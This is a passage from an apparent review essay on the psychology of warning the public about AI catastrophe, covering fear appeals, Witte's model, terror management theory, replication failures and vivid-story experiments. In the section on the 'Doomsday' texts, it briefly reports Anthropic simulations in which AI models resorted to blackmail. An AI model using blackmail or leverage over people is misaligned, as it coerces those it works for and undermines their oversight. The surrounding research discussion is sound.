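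Small additions could then help distinguish between the explanations. If people are seizing on counterexamples, changing "everyone" to "almost everyone" should remove much of the discount. If they suspect poor calibration, evidence of the speaker's good forecasting record should reduce it, as should an explanation of why anyone could be so sure. If the claim is too far from their own view, "almost everyone" will do little for a listener who started at 1%, and the discount should grow with the distance between that starting point and the message. To check for reactance, the researchers could add "you must accept this" to some versions and measure anger. The Bayesian account also predicts that people will discount certainty more after reading accurate evidence that speakers on a topic often overstate their case, and less after reading accurate evidence that they seldom do.

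The main outcome should be each participant's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which the researchers would ask for before and after the message. They should ask separately about trust in the speaker and support for a policy. The study would also have to be large. If the true difference between two wordings were 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of many effects in this literature, the researchers would need roughly 1,570 people per wording for an 80% chance of detecting it. They should also survey participants again some weeks later, after participants have read something that conflicts with the warning, because the confident announcement in the vaccine experiment did no harm until people received conflicting information.

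## Defensive dismissal when a threat comes without a remedy

Even a carefully calibrated warning can frighten people. They can relieve the fear by reducing the danger, deciding there is no danger, or thinking about something else. Defensive dismissal means rejecting or avoiding a threatening message because doing so relieves distress, not because its evidence is weak. Many psychologists expect this response most when a message describes a severe threat and offers no way to reduce it.

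### What dismissal looks like

The psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an early experiment on this in 1953. They gave high school students one of three talks about tooth decay, and the mildest talk did most to change what the students reported doing about their teeth. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they identified, which include inattention, hostility toward the speaker, forgetting the message and playing down the threat. Someone who hears that AI could end humanity might react in similar ways:

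- denial, such as insisting that a computer program can't kill anyone;
- minimizing, such as granting that there may be accidents but assuming that engineers will sort them out;
- avoidance, such as changing the subject or scrolling past;
- attacking the message, such as calling the speaker a crank with a book to sell.

These reactions alone don't show why people have them. A programmer may have thought hard about AI and concluded that engineers will sort it out. Such a reaction is biased to the extent that it depends on how unpleasant it is to believe in the danger rather than on evidence about the danger.

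Researchers could apply that standard by giving two groups the same evidence about AI and telling only one group about a workable remedy. They would then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is if nobody acts. Hearing about a remedy shouldn't change that estimate, so if the group that heard about one gave higher estimates, the other group may have been playing down the risk to avoid feeling hopeless. The researchers would also have to measure trust in the speaker, because a speaker with a plan may seem more competent.

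### Witte's model, step by step

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the best-known account of these reactions in 1992. It is called the extended parallel process model, and it concerns fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by describing a serious harm that may befall the audience. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* sets out its steps:

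1. The listener judges the threat by its severity (how bad it would be) and by their own susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems minor or remote, they have little reason to respond.
2. If the threat seems serious, the listener judges efficacy. This has two parts: response efficacy, the belief that the remedy would work, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out or help bring it about.
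3. If efficacy seems high, the listener acts against the danger. If it seems low, the listener manages the fear instead.

Witte called these two outcomes danger control and fear control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives seeking information and planning to get vaccinated as examples of danger control, and avoidance, minimization and message rejection as examples of fear control.

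Suppose a woman reads that companies are racing to build machines that outthink every human, that nobody knows how to control such machines, and that she and everyone she loves could die within ten years. The threat is severe and includes her. If she finds it far-fetched, she shrugs it off and thinks no further about it. If she finds it plausible, she looks for something to do about it, but the text offers nothing. Giving up her own chatbot wouldn't stop anyone from building the machines. The model predicts that she will decide the writer is exaggerating, or close the page and try not to think about it.

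Now suppose the same text also explains that training such machines takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which governments can track, and that a proposed law would let regulators stop a dangerous training run. Her senator is undecided, and the senator's office counts calls. The threat is the same as before, but if she thinks the law would work and that her call would help, the model predicts that she will call. If she thinks a rival country would build the machines anyway, response efficacy is low. If she thinks nobody listens to callers, self-efficacy is low. In either case she may go back to managing her fear even though the text mentions a remedy, because efficacy depends on what she believes.

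Fear control could also help explain why so many people agree that AI may cause extinction but don't treat it as a priority. Someone who avoids a subject can still answer honestly when a pollster asks about it. Jain's poll can't show whether this happened, because it did not measure efficacy.

### What health warnings have shown

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones did. Strong appeals changed behavior most when paired with high-efficacy messages, and produced the most defensive reactions when paired with low-efficacy messages.

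*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a larger analysis, was more favorable to fear appeals. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total and found an average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior of 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 61% of people who received a fear appeal would score above the comparison group's median. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those without one.

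Tannenbaum and colleagues used these figures to test two versions of the efficacy hypothesis. The results supported the weak version, that fear works less well without an efficacy statement. The researchers found no sign that fear without such a statement backfires, as the strong version claims, and no reliable backfire for any kind of message, behavior or audience they examined. They also checked the old idea that too much fear is counterproductive, using 21 samples that compared at least three levels of frightening content. High and moderate levels did about equally well.

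Two years earlier, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did afterward. Six studies qualified. In these, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, and the effect was 0.31 standard deviations. When efficacy was low, the estimated effect was negative, though it fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers concluded that campaigners should use threats only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. In a 2018 review, *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues went further and argued that fear changes behavior only under "specific, rare circumstances."

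### Why the two camps disagree

Fear appeals are disputed partly because most of the evidence for them concerns attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covered 54 articles and found generally favorable effects on attitudes, intentions and information seeking. Only one article measured behavior. That study compared a tetanus flipchart that included a fear appeal with one that didn't, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

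The camps also make different comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly compared studies whose messages contained an efficacy statement with studies whose messages did not. Those studies also differed in topic, audience and much else, so the statement may not account for the whole gap between 0.43 and 0.21. To avoid this problem, Peters and colleagues required each experiment to cross threat with efficacy. That left them with only six studies, so one more could easily change the pattern they found.

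Single experiments can support either side. In one that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, Smerecnik and Ruiter wrote messages about HIV. The threat raised people's intentions to protect themselves by 0.76 standard deviations when the message said that condoms prevent infection, but lowered them by 0.19 when it said that infection was possible even with a condom. But in Wurtele and Maddux's experiment on exercise, the threat had its largest effect, 1.42, on women who read nothing about efficacy. Each of these figures is based on 30 or 40 people.

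The most important difference for AI is that few people already have a remedy for superintelligence in mind when a warning omits one. A leaflet about tetanus may not say that the vaccine works, but most readers already know that it does. The same is true of quitting smoking or wearing a seat belt. So the messages without efficacy statements in the 2015 analysis reached many people who had a remedy in mind anyway, which may be why fear worked on them. A bare AI warning may therefore leave its audience closer to the helpless state that worries Peters and colleagues than a bare warning about tetanus would.

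Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated messages that left out efficacy (whether the remedy works and whether people can carry it out) from messages that cast doubt on it. They analyzed 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behavior as outcomes. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect of 0.23, which is evidence that such messages don't generally backfire. Messages that described the recommended action as difficult had an effect of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

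They also found a larger effect when messages said that the remedy works, but not when messages told people that they could carry it out (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). Earlier analyses had usually combined these two kinds of efficacy information. Only one study in the collection had varied them independently, so this result also depends mainly on comparisons between studies.

| Analysis | Comparisons | Outcomes | Effect of fear with the remedy supported | Effect of fear otherwise |
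|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 | Attitudes, intentions, behavior | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 | Intentions, behavior | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 | Behavior | 0.31 | None detected |

Both camps agree that fear appeals work better when people believe they can act and have little effect on people who feel helpless. They disagree about whether fear appeals make helpless people respond worse. An advocate can act on the shared finding without settling that dispute.

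A more alarming message doesn't always frighten people more. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment with roughly 370 people in which a more threatening article barely raised the sense of threat (16.86 against 16.53 on the researchers' scale) and did not raise intentions to take precautions. The researchers also tried, without success, to change how well people thought the precautions worked. After months of COVID news, participants perhaps had little left to learn from one article. Someone who has never heard a serious argument about AI could respond more strongly.

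Research on health messages is an imperfect guide to communicating AI risk, because a person can usually deal with a health threat alone. Environmental threats are more like AI in this respect. Across 11 comparisons, Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals about environmental threats had an average effect of 0.06 on intentions and behavior, compared with 0.55 for those about cancer.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI

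Frightening news about AI seems to raise belief in the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis, who surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults before and after they read or watched a media item about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no comparison group, and participants who had just watched a video called "LAST WARNING" could guess what the researcher was looking for. The average could also have risen even if some participants became more resistant to the idea.

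In a better-controlled test reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

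The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of the fear article's readers chose "extremely high," compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If fear without a remedy had driven many readers into denial, that share should have been larger than the control group's.

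But readers found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. Their doubt could be a mild form of attacking the message or a fair response to a one-sided article, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

One of the two policy remedies the experiment asked about was a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it above the control group's level, with no significant difference between them. According to an automatically generated summary under the post, hope created more support, but the hope article's lead was small enough to be chance. People who felt more fear supported the agency more, as did people who thought regulation would be effective. The hope article was better at giving readers that impression.

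The other remedy was a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article raised support for it the most. Hopeful feelings were associated with less support, perhaps because the hope article persuaded readers that the problem was already being handled. Both articles also slightly raised people's intentions to read more about AI risk or talk about it.

These results are compatible with Witte's model, because the survey itself supplied a remedy. Someone who had read a frightening article could express support for a pause with one click, without needing to believe they could bring one about. The experiment also measured emotions instead of assigning them. People who already wanted strict rules may have felt more fear when they read about the risks, in which case the fear did not cause the support.

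One commenter noted another weakness in the study. It used only one article for each emotional tone, so any difference between two articles' effects might come from an example or a clumsy paragraph in one of them. Johanna acknowledges other problems, including testing too many things without firm hypotheses and having trouble choosing the statistical analyses, and asks readers to treat the results with caution. A follow-up could use several articles for each tone and add a specific remedy to half of the frightening ones.

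### The "Doomsday" texts

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) mainly compared texts that described AI in human terms with texts that didn't, and found little difference. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another group a packet of frightening texts called "Doomsday." It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an account by the AI company Anthropic of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

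After people who failed a reading test were excluded, 97 US adults remained in this group. The study reports its results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On whether AI is good or bad for society, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and opinions became more negative. Confidence that testing can make AI systems safe also fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The evidence for a change in views on whether humans could lose control of AI was inconclusive. That question is the closest to an AI risk argument, so the study leaves open whether the packet made people take the argument more seriously.

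The large factor for societal impact measures how sure one can be that there was a change, but not its size. The evidence on safety testing is weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the apparent drop may come from the questions. The analysis of the Doomsday packet also compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with another group's.

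If the drop in confidence is real, people who warn about AI face a difficulty that health campaigners seldom do. A warning about tetanus doesn't make the vaccine seem less effective. But much of the case that AI is dangerous rests on existing safeguards not working, so the same evidence can make the threat seem greater and the safeguards seem weaker. An advocate who says that safety testing is unreliable may be right, but then has to explain what would work better.

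None of these studies could observe avoidance properly. Participants in the Doomsday group earned $16.50 and had to answer questions about each text, so they had good reasons to keep reading. Outside a study, people who dislike a frightening article can stop after the headline. An experiment could measure avoidance by letting participants choose what to read next, or by counting how many open a link about AI a week later.

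### Sharing a warning and acting on it

Whether a gloomy message seems to work can depend on which outcome researchers measure. In a 2024 climate study, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action in 63 countries. A gloomy text about the consequences of climate change, meant to provoke negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other approach. But it did not increase the effort they put into a tedious number-checking task that earned real trees for planting.

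The result fits the idea that fear prompts easy reactions more readily than effort. But none of the other ten approaches increased tree planting either, including one that described successful collective action, so the failure can't be blamed on a gloomy message that offered no remedy. It suggests that a few minutes of reading rarely makes people work harder for a cause, whatever the tone.

The AI studies measured responses that take little effort, such as supporting a pause in a survey or saying that one intends to discuss AI within six months. A frightening message could increase those responses without leading anyone to call a legislator.

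### What kind of remedy to offer

The evidence supports following an AI warning with a remedy and reasons to think the remedy would work. Health studies favor this, and the Oxford results suggest that people who believe regulation would be effective are more likely to support it. The case against frightening people at all is weaker. Fear messages without an efficacy statement worked on average in the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, most of which tested health messages, and they raised perceived risk in the Oxford experiment. It is less certain that they work as well in real campaigns.

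Another objection to frightening audiences is that it distresses them. One commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory summary didn't want to measure success by how many more people had "a new nightmare to stress them out." They proposed telling the public that researchers are already working on the problem, then asking whether society should fund them. The organization replied that people have a right to know about the danger and can handle their emotions.

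Others are already carrying out the remedy in the commenter's proposal, while Witte's model concerns remedies that depend on the listener. Telling people that "experts are working on this" may comfort them enough that they do nothing, and the link between hopeful feelings and lower support for a pause is some evidence of this. Saying "This can be prevented, but the law that would do it hasn't passed" offers hope while leaving people something to do.

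It is harder to say what one person can do about AI risk. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it regardless of what the neighbors do, but nobody can protect themselves from an AI catastrophe alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of everyone dying is 10%, that a licensing law would halve it, and that one phone call has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the law passes. The call then lowers the caller's own risk by 0.05 × 0.000001, or one in 20 million. That is little benefit for five minutes of effort if the caller cares only about their own safety. But the call lowers everyone else's risk by the same amount, which saves 400 lives on average in a world of eight billion people.

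A person who feels unable to protect themselves from AI is not mistaken, and an advocate who tells each listener "you can stop this" is exaggerating. An advocate can accurately say that enough people acting together could get a law passed. Psychologists call a group's belief in what it can do together collective efficacy. Research on health warnings provides little evidence about it, because most of the recommended actions were things individuals do for themselves. For the same reason, it would be risky to conclude from Bigsby and Albarracín that self-efficacy doesn't matter for AI. Most people already know they can get a vaccine, so telling them may add nothing, but they may have no idea how to influence AI policy.

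A specific request could help with that. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) rather than an ongoing one (0.21). This was again a comparison between different studies, but it gives some reason to ask people to make one call about a bill before asking them for lasting commitment to a movement.

The request also has to match what the advocate believes. A six-month pause is easy to explain and support, but someone who thinks the problem will take decades to solve can't honestly present the pause as the solution. They could describe it as a first step and say what should happen during those months. If they believe only an international ban would work, they should say so, even though many listeners will doubt that governments could agree on one. Citing past arms control treaties might make a ban seem more achievable,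 but the advocate should also acknowledge how those treaties differ from a ban on AI.

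## Whether reminders of death make people turn away

Research on fear appeals suggests that people can act on a frightening warning if they see something worth doing about it. However, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction remind people of their own death, which triggers defenses that lead most of them to dismiss the message. They write that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it."

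### The mortality argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes people think about their own death.
2. Thinking about death causes intense anxiety, and people defend themselves by protecting their self-esteem and the worldview they already hold.
3. This defense leads them to minimize, avoid or reject the message.
4. Most people react this way. Those who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to face the subject and still act.

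If this is right, repeating the warning to more people won't build a movement. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children instead.

The paper takes its psychology from research on other subjects, and acknowledges that applying it to AI is "inferential" and has no direct experimental support. Its evidence about AI is mostly a pattern in public behavior. Warnings of extinction have been prominent since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, yet no mass movement has followed and few people search Google for "AI extinction." Existential risk also ranked last of six themes in the paper's own message test. But people might not act because they see nothing useful to do, or because other problems seem more urgent. The paper also cites polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Losing control need not mean dying, but that much concern would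 be surprising if the public couldn't engage with the subject.

### What terror management theory predicts

The argument draws on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. They start from the fact that people want to stay alive, as other animals do, but also know they will die. According to *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues, 2021), people control the resulting terror with self-esteem, close relationships and a cultural worldview, meaning shared beliefs about what the world is like and how to live well. A worldview may promise life after death, and may also offer symbolic immortality through a family or nation that will outlast the believer.

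Researchers usually test the theory with a mortality salience experiment. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. Others write about something like dental pain or watching television. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task. After that, they might read an essay criticizing the United States, supposedly by an immigrant, and rate its author. If Americans who wrote about death judge the author more harshly, researchers call this worldview defense.

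The unrelated task matters because the theory distinguishes between how people react while they are thinking about death and how they react a little later:

| | Proximal defense | Distal defense |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | While death is on the person's mind | Once attention has moved on but thoughts of death are still close to the surface |
| What people do | Suppress the thought, deny that they are at risk, or try to reduce the risk | Hold more firmly to their worldview and seek self-esteem |
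| After an AI warning | Close the article, decide it won't happen in their lifetime, or look for a way to help | Become firmer in their politics, religion or patriotism |

Closing the article would be like turning off a news report about death tolls, which *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives as an example of a proximal defense. But taking precautions is also a proximal defense. Pyszczynski and colleagues cite surveys in which 92% of people followed guidelines for avoiding COVID at least to some extent, and suggest that following them may have been the most common proximal response to the pandemic.

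Distal defense could push people in either direction on AI. A reader who believes in technological progress might become more attached to it, while one who distrusts Silicon Valley might become more hostile to AI. Pyszczynski and colleagues, who are leading proponents of the theory, argue that background thoughts of death during the pandemic probably intensified the protests after police killed George Floyd. That is speculation, but they evidently think reminders of death can help to mobilize people. So even if the theory is correct, most people won't necessarily reject an extinction warning.

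### The replication record

Recent tests have cast doubt on the theory, but for a long time the evidence for it looked strong. Treger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 277 experiments that found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and the predicted reactions.

In the best known of these replications, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff), 21 American labs repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, this time with more than 2,200 people. To learn whether expert help makes a replication more likely to succeed, the organizers randomly assigned half the labs to follow a procedure they had worked out with several of the original researchers. The other labs designed their own. Neither group found the effect. Lakens (2022) reports the published result for 1,550 participants at 17 labs. Those who had thought about death defended their worldview more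 by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

Defenders of the theory objected to the study's timing and analysis. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, and at least one of the original researchers had said they wouldn't run the study around Donald Trump's election. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski argued that the organizers' plan, registered in advance, required at least 40 people in each condition at each lab. When they included only the labs that met this requirement, they found a significant effect.

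In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues checked how much such choices matter by analyzing 45 versions of the data, each with a different rule for which people and labs to include. In 43 versions the evidence was against an effect, though sometimes only weakly. The other two favored an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7, and used less than half of the data. The strictest version that Chatard's team had used kept 225 people, about a tenth of the original sample, which is too few for a firm conclusion either way.

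Treger and colleagues wanted to extend the theory, but failed to reproduce its basic effect in five studies. In one of these, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, which is closer to an AI warning than the usual prompt. The theory seems to imply that this should be especially threatening, because extinction would also destroy the families and nations that offer symbolic immortality. Yet this group's responses did not differ reliably from those of people who wrote about dental pain. One analysis suggested that the group judged an essay's author more harshly than people who wrote about their own death, but the statistical model as a whole was not significant, so this may well be chance.

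There is also evidence against the theory's account of timing. Its proponents have held that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that the thoughts return after a few minutes. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), 3,447 students at 22 labs wrote about death or dental pain. Some then completed word fragments such as "coff" followed by two blanks, which can become "coffee" or "coffin." Writing about death led to slightly more death-related words, an average of 0.17 more out of a possible six. But thoughts of death were more accessible immediately after the writing task than after a delay, the reverse of what suppression predicts. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* treats this contradiction as a serious problem for the theory. The experiment does support the first step of the mortality argument, that a text can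 make people think of death, but it didn't test whether they then reject anything.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the literature to believe. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed at least 643 studies. They concluded that some reflect real effects, but that most were too small to detect them reliably and many findings may be spurious. They recommend that future researchers expect a correlation of 0.18, about half the earlier average. A study with around 28 people per group, the typical size in past research, would detect such an effect only about a quarter of the time. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a hostile blog post about the review, argues that the typical effect is close to zero. It estimates that at most 43% of the significant results are false positives, but the uncertainty around that maximum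 runs from 20% to 100%, so the analysis leaves open whether most of the results are false.

Even the higher estimate, a correlation of 0.18, offers little support for the claim that most people can't engage. At that correlation, about 64% of people reminded of death would defend their worldview more than the median person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the reminder had no effect.

Many Labs 4 measured only worldview defense, though, so it can't show whether people deny or avoid a threat while they are thinking about it. Research on fear appeals is more relevant because many health warnings mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find that those warnings reliably backfire.

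### Dire messages and a just world

People might also reject a dire message because it conflicts with their belief that the world is fair. The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people need to believe that they and others generally get what they deserve. A catastrophe that kills everyone, including children, would contradict this belief, and people can protect the belief by deciding that the catastrophe isn't real.

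Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested the idea on climate change in 2011. In one experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read an article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more skeptical about global warming if they read the dire ending. In the other experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it isn't, then watched alarming videos about the climate. Those given the just-world sentences were more skeptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

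Both samples were small, especially for detecting an effect that depends on the reader's beliefs as well as on the message. Scrambled sentences are also a subtle kind of prompt, and such prompts have often failed to work in later replications. The hopeful article offered solutions, so the students may have been responding to whether an article did so rather than to a threat to their sense of justice.

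Larger collections of studies don't show that fear appeals generally backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín's average effect for fear appeals about environmental threats was close to zero, but not negative. That average could still include opposite reactions, if dire messages persuade some people and put off those who believe most strongly in a just world. An experiment on AI could test this by measuring just-world belief several weeks before participants read a warning, so that the questions don't influence how they respond to it.

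### Choosing not to know

People sometimes avoid bad news even when it is free and might be useful, which psychologists call information avoidance. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, choose not to take the test that would show whether they will develop it. Investors check their portfolios less often when the market falls. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of news audiences in dozens of countries, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, and the most common reason was its effect on their mood.

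Thoughts of death may be one reason people turn away from AI risk arguments. *Coping with mortality salience* cites research in which reminders of a terrorist attack raised death anxiety, which led people to avoid information. But investors also avoid news of financial losses, so avoidance alone doesn't show that fear of death is responsible, and many people may just dislike feeling bad.

Avoiding a message is also different from rejecting it. Someone who scrolls past an article about extinction may already believe it, and may read a similar one next week when they are in a better mood. Avoidance can be reasonable, too. A person may decline a test for an incurable disease because they prefer hope to certainty, although the result could help them plan. If people avoid AI warnings for the same reason, they may be more willing to read one that explains early on what can be done.

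### *The Day After*

In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. It ends with a statement that a real attack would probably be worse. The size of its audience suggests that reminders of death don't make most people turn away.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider it a success that affected public opinion and policy. They explain in a footnote that nuclear war was less abstract than an AI catastrophe. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

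This may explain why the film felt real, but it weakens the argument about mortality, because memories of burning cities should make death more vivid and people more defensive. If people can face a vision of mass death as long as it resembles something that has already happened, then the obstacle for AI warnings is that the danger is unfamiliar. Trippenbach and colleagues make that argument separately, and it doesn't depend on terror management theory.

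The film's influence is also less clear than its reputation suggests. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed," but surveys taken around the broadcast mostly found that it made people think and worry more about nuclear war and did little to change their views on arms policy. Still, a huge audience chose to watch a film about mass death and kept thinking about it afterward.

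The AI story that Trippenbach and colleagues hold up as a model is also about death. In August 2025, newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose family blamed a chatbot. Google searches about AI and suicide rose sharply, as did searches for AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the response partly to how easily parents can imagine losing a child. For parents, the story was a very painful reminder of death, yet it seems to have drawn people in.

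Extinction warnings have not driven people away in studies either. The frightening article in the Oxford experiment raised perceived risk, and after the Harvard book talk far more people raised their estimates than lowered them. These results are evidence against the idea that people reject a warning once they have heard it. But the participants had agreed to read or listen, so the results don't show whether many people would avoid a warning if they could.

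The evidence therefore supports only a modest version of the mortality argument. Some people will probably avoid a grim article about AI, and thoughts of death may be one reason. There is no good evidence that most people are unable to engage with such an article, or that members of the AI safety community are unusually able to. An advocate who believes AI could kill everyone has little reason to hide that belief.

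An experiment could test directly whether reminders of death turn people away. Researchers would offer people a choice of articles, randomly assigning them to see either a headline about an AI that kills everyone or one about an AI that takes control forever but keeps everyone alive and comfortable. Both outcomes are catastrophic and unprecedented, but only the first involves death. If fear of death drives people away, fewer should choose the first article, and those who do should stop reading sooner. The researchers would also need to ask how plausible each outcome seemed, because people might skip the deadlier story because they don't believe it.

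## Events without precedent: vividness, scale and speed

People who hear a warning about an AI catastrophe have no memory of one to compare it with, and no photographs like those of Hiroshima that *The Day After* could draw on. They also have to imagine a disaster larger than any in history, caused by a technology that may improve faster than they expect. Psychologists have studied each of these difficulties, mostly on topics other than AI.

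### Judging by what comes to mind

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1973, they reported asking 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words like "kitchen" are easier to think of than words like "acknowledge."

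The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easy to remember, but it doesn't help with things that have never happened. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an argument that the shortcut leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and rare, very large disasters.

AI risk arguments are about machines more capable than any that exist, so "AI has never done anything like that" is a weak reply, though a natural one. Such machines could not have caused a catastrophe yet, whether or not they would be dangerous, so the absence of one favors neither view. It is evidence only against predictions that existing systems would already have caused one.

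Most people can picture an AI catastrophe anyway, because they have seen one in a film. Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but also leave the impression that the danger belongs with superhero villains. That is plausible, but the availability heuristic alone predicts that decades of killer robots would make people overestimate the danger, because examples come to mind easily. Films probably both raise and lower people's estimates, but they can lower them only if viewers remember that the image came from fiction and hold that against the argument.

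News can also inflate people's sense of a risk, especially when coverage prompts more coverage, which researchers call an availability cascade. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that reports of a teenager's suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are.

### An experiment with vivid stories

A story can give people an example of an event they have no memory of. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led in 2023–24 as an honours thesis. The team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them for consistency. Each risk had one story about a single victim and another that used statistics to describe the scope of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United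 States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

Concern rose whichever story people read, but everyone read about AI, so there was no comparison group for that rise. The difference in concern between readers of the two versions is more informative, but it is small. People who read about a single victim scored 0.06 higher on the concern measure than those who read statistics (p = 0.016). In a sample of this size, that p-value corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

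The result is an example of the identifiable-victim effect, people's tendency to feel more for one particular person in trouble, and do more to help, than for many people described by statistics. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. A later and larger replication found no such difference, and a meta-analysis of similar studies found an average correlation of only 0.05. A small effect for the AI stories is therefore unsurprising.

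The post attributes the effect to vividness, but seems to contradict itself about which stories were more vivid. According to the text, participants found the single-victim stories more vivid. According to a figure caption, they found them less vivid. The statistics support the text. In the main analysis, the team coded single victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and the part of the effect that ran through vividness was −0.04. That figure is the product of two others:

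- how much vividness changed from the single-victim version to the statistical one;
- how much concern changed as vividness increased.

If vividness increased concern, as the post concludes, the product can be negative only if the statistical stories were less vivid. The caption can be right only if vividness reduced concern, which would make the post's advice backward. The caption also uses a different coding, 0 and 1, so someone most likely reversed the labels. Other researchers can check this against the team's data, which is online.

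Once the analysis accounted for vividness, the remaining difference between the versions was too small to distinguish from zero. But the team did not vary vividness separately, so people may have called a story vivid because it worried them.

The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one the team had invented instead of taking from the news, so a story doesn't have to be about a real event to affect people. But poisoning is a familiar kind of harm, and the risks listed in the post don't include extinction or losing control of AI.

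One reader of the post objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people come to understand something true. According to the post, vividness can go too far, as it may have in the television series *Chernobyl*'s depiction of nuclear power.

### What detail costs

A vivid story needs details, and each one makes the whole story less probable. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The mathematics of probability is enough to show that this is an error.

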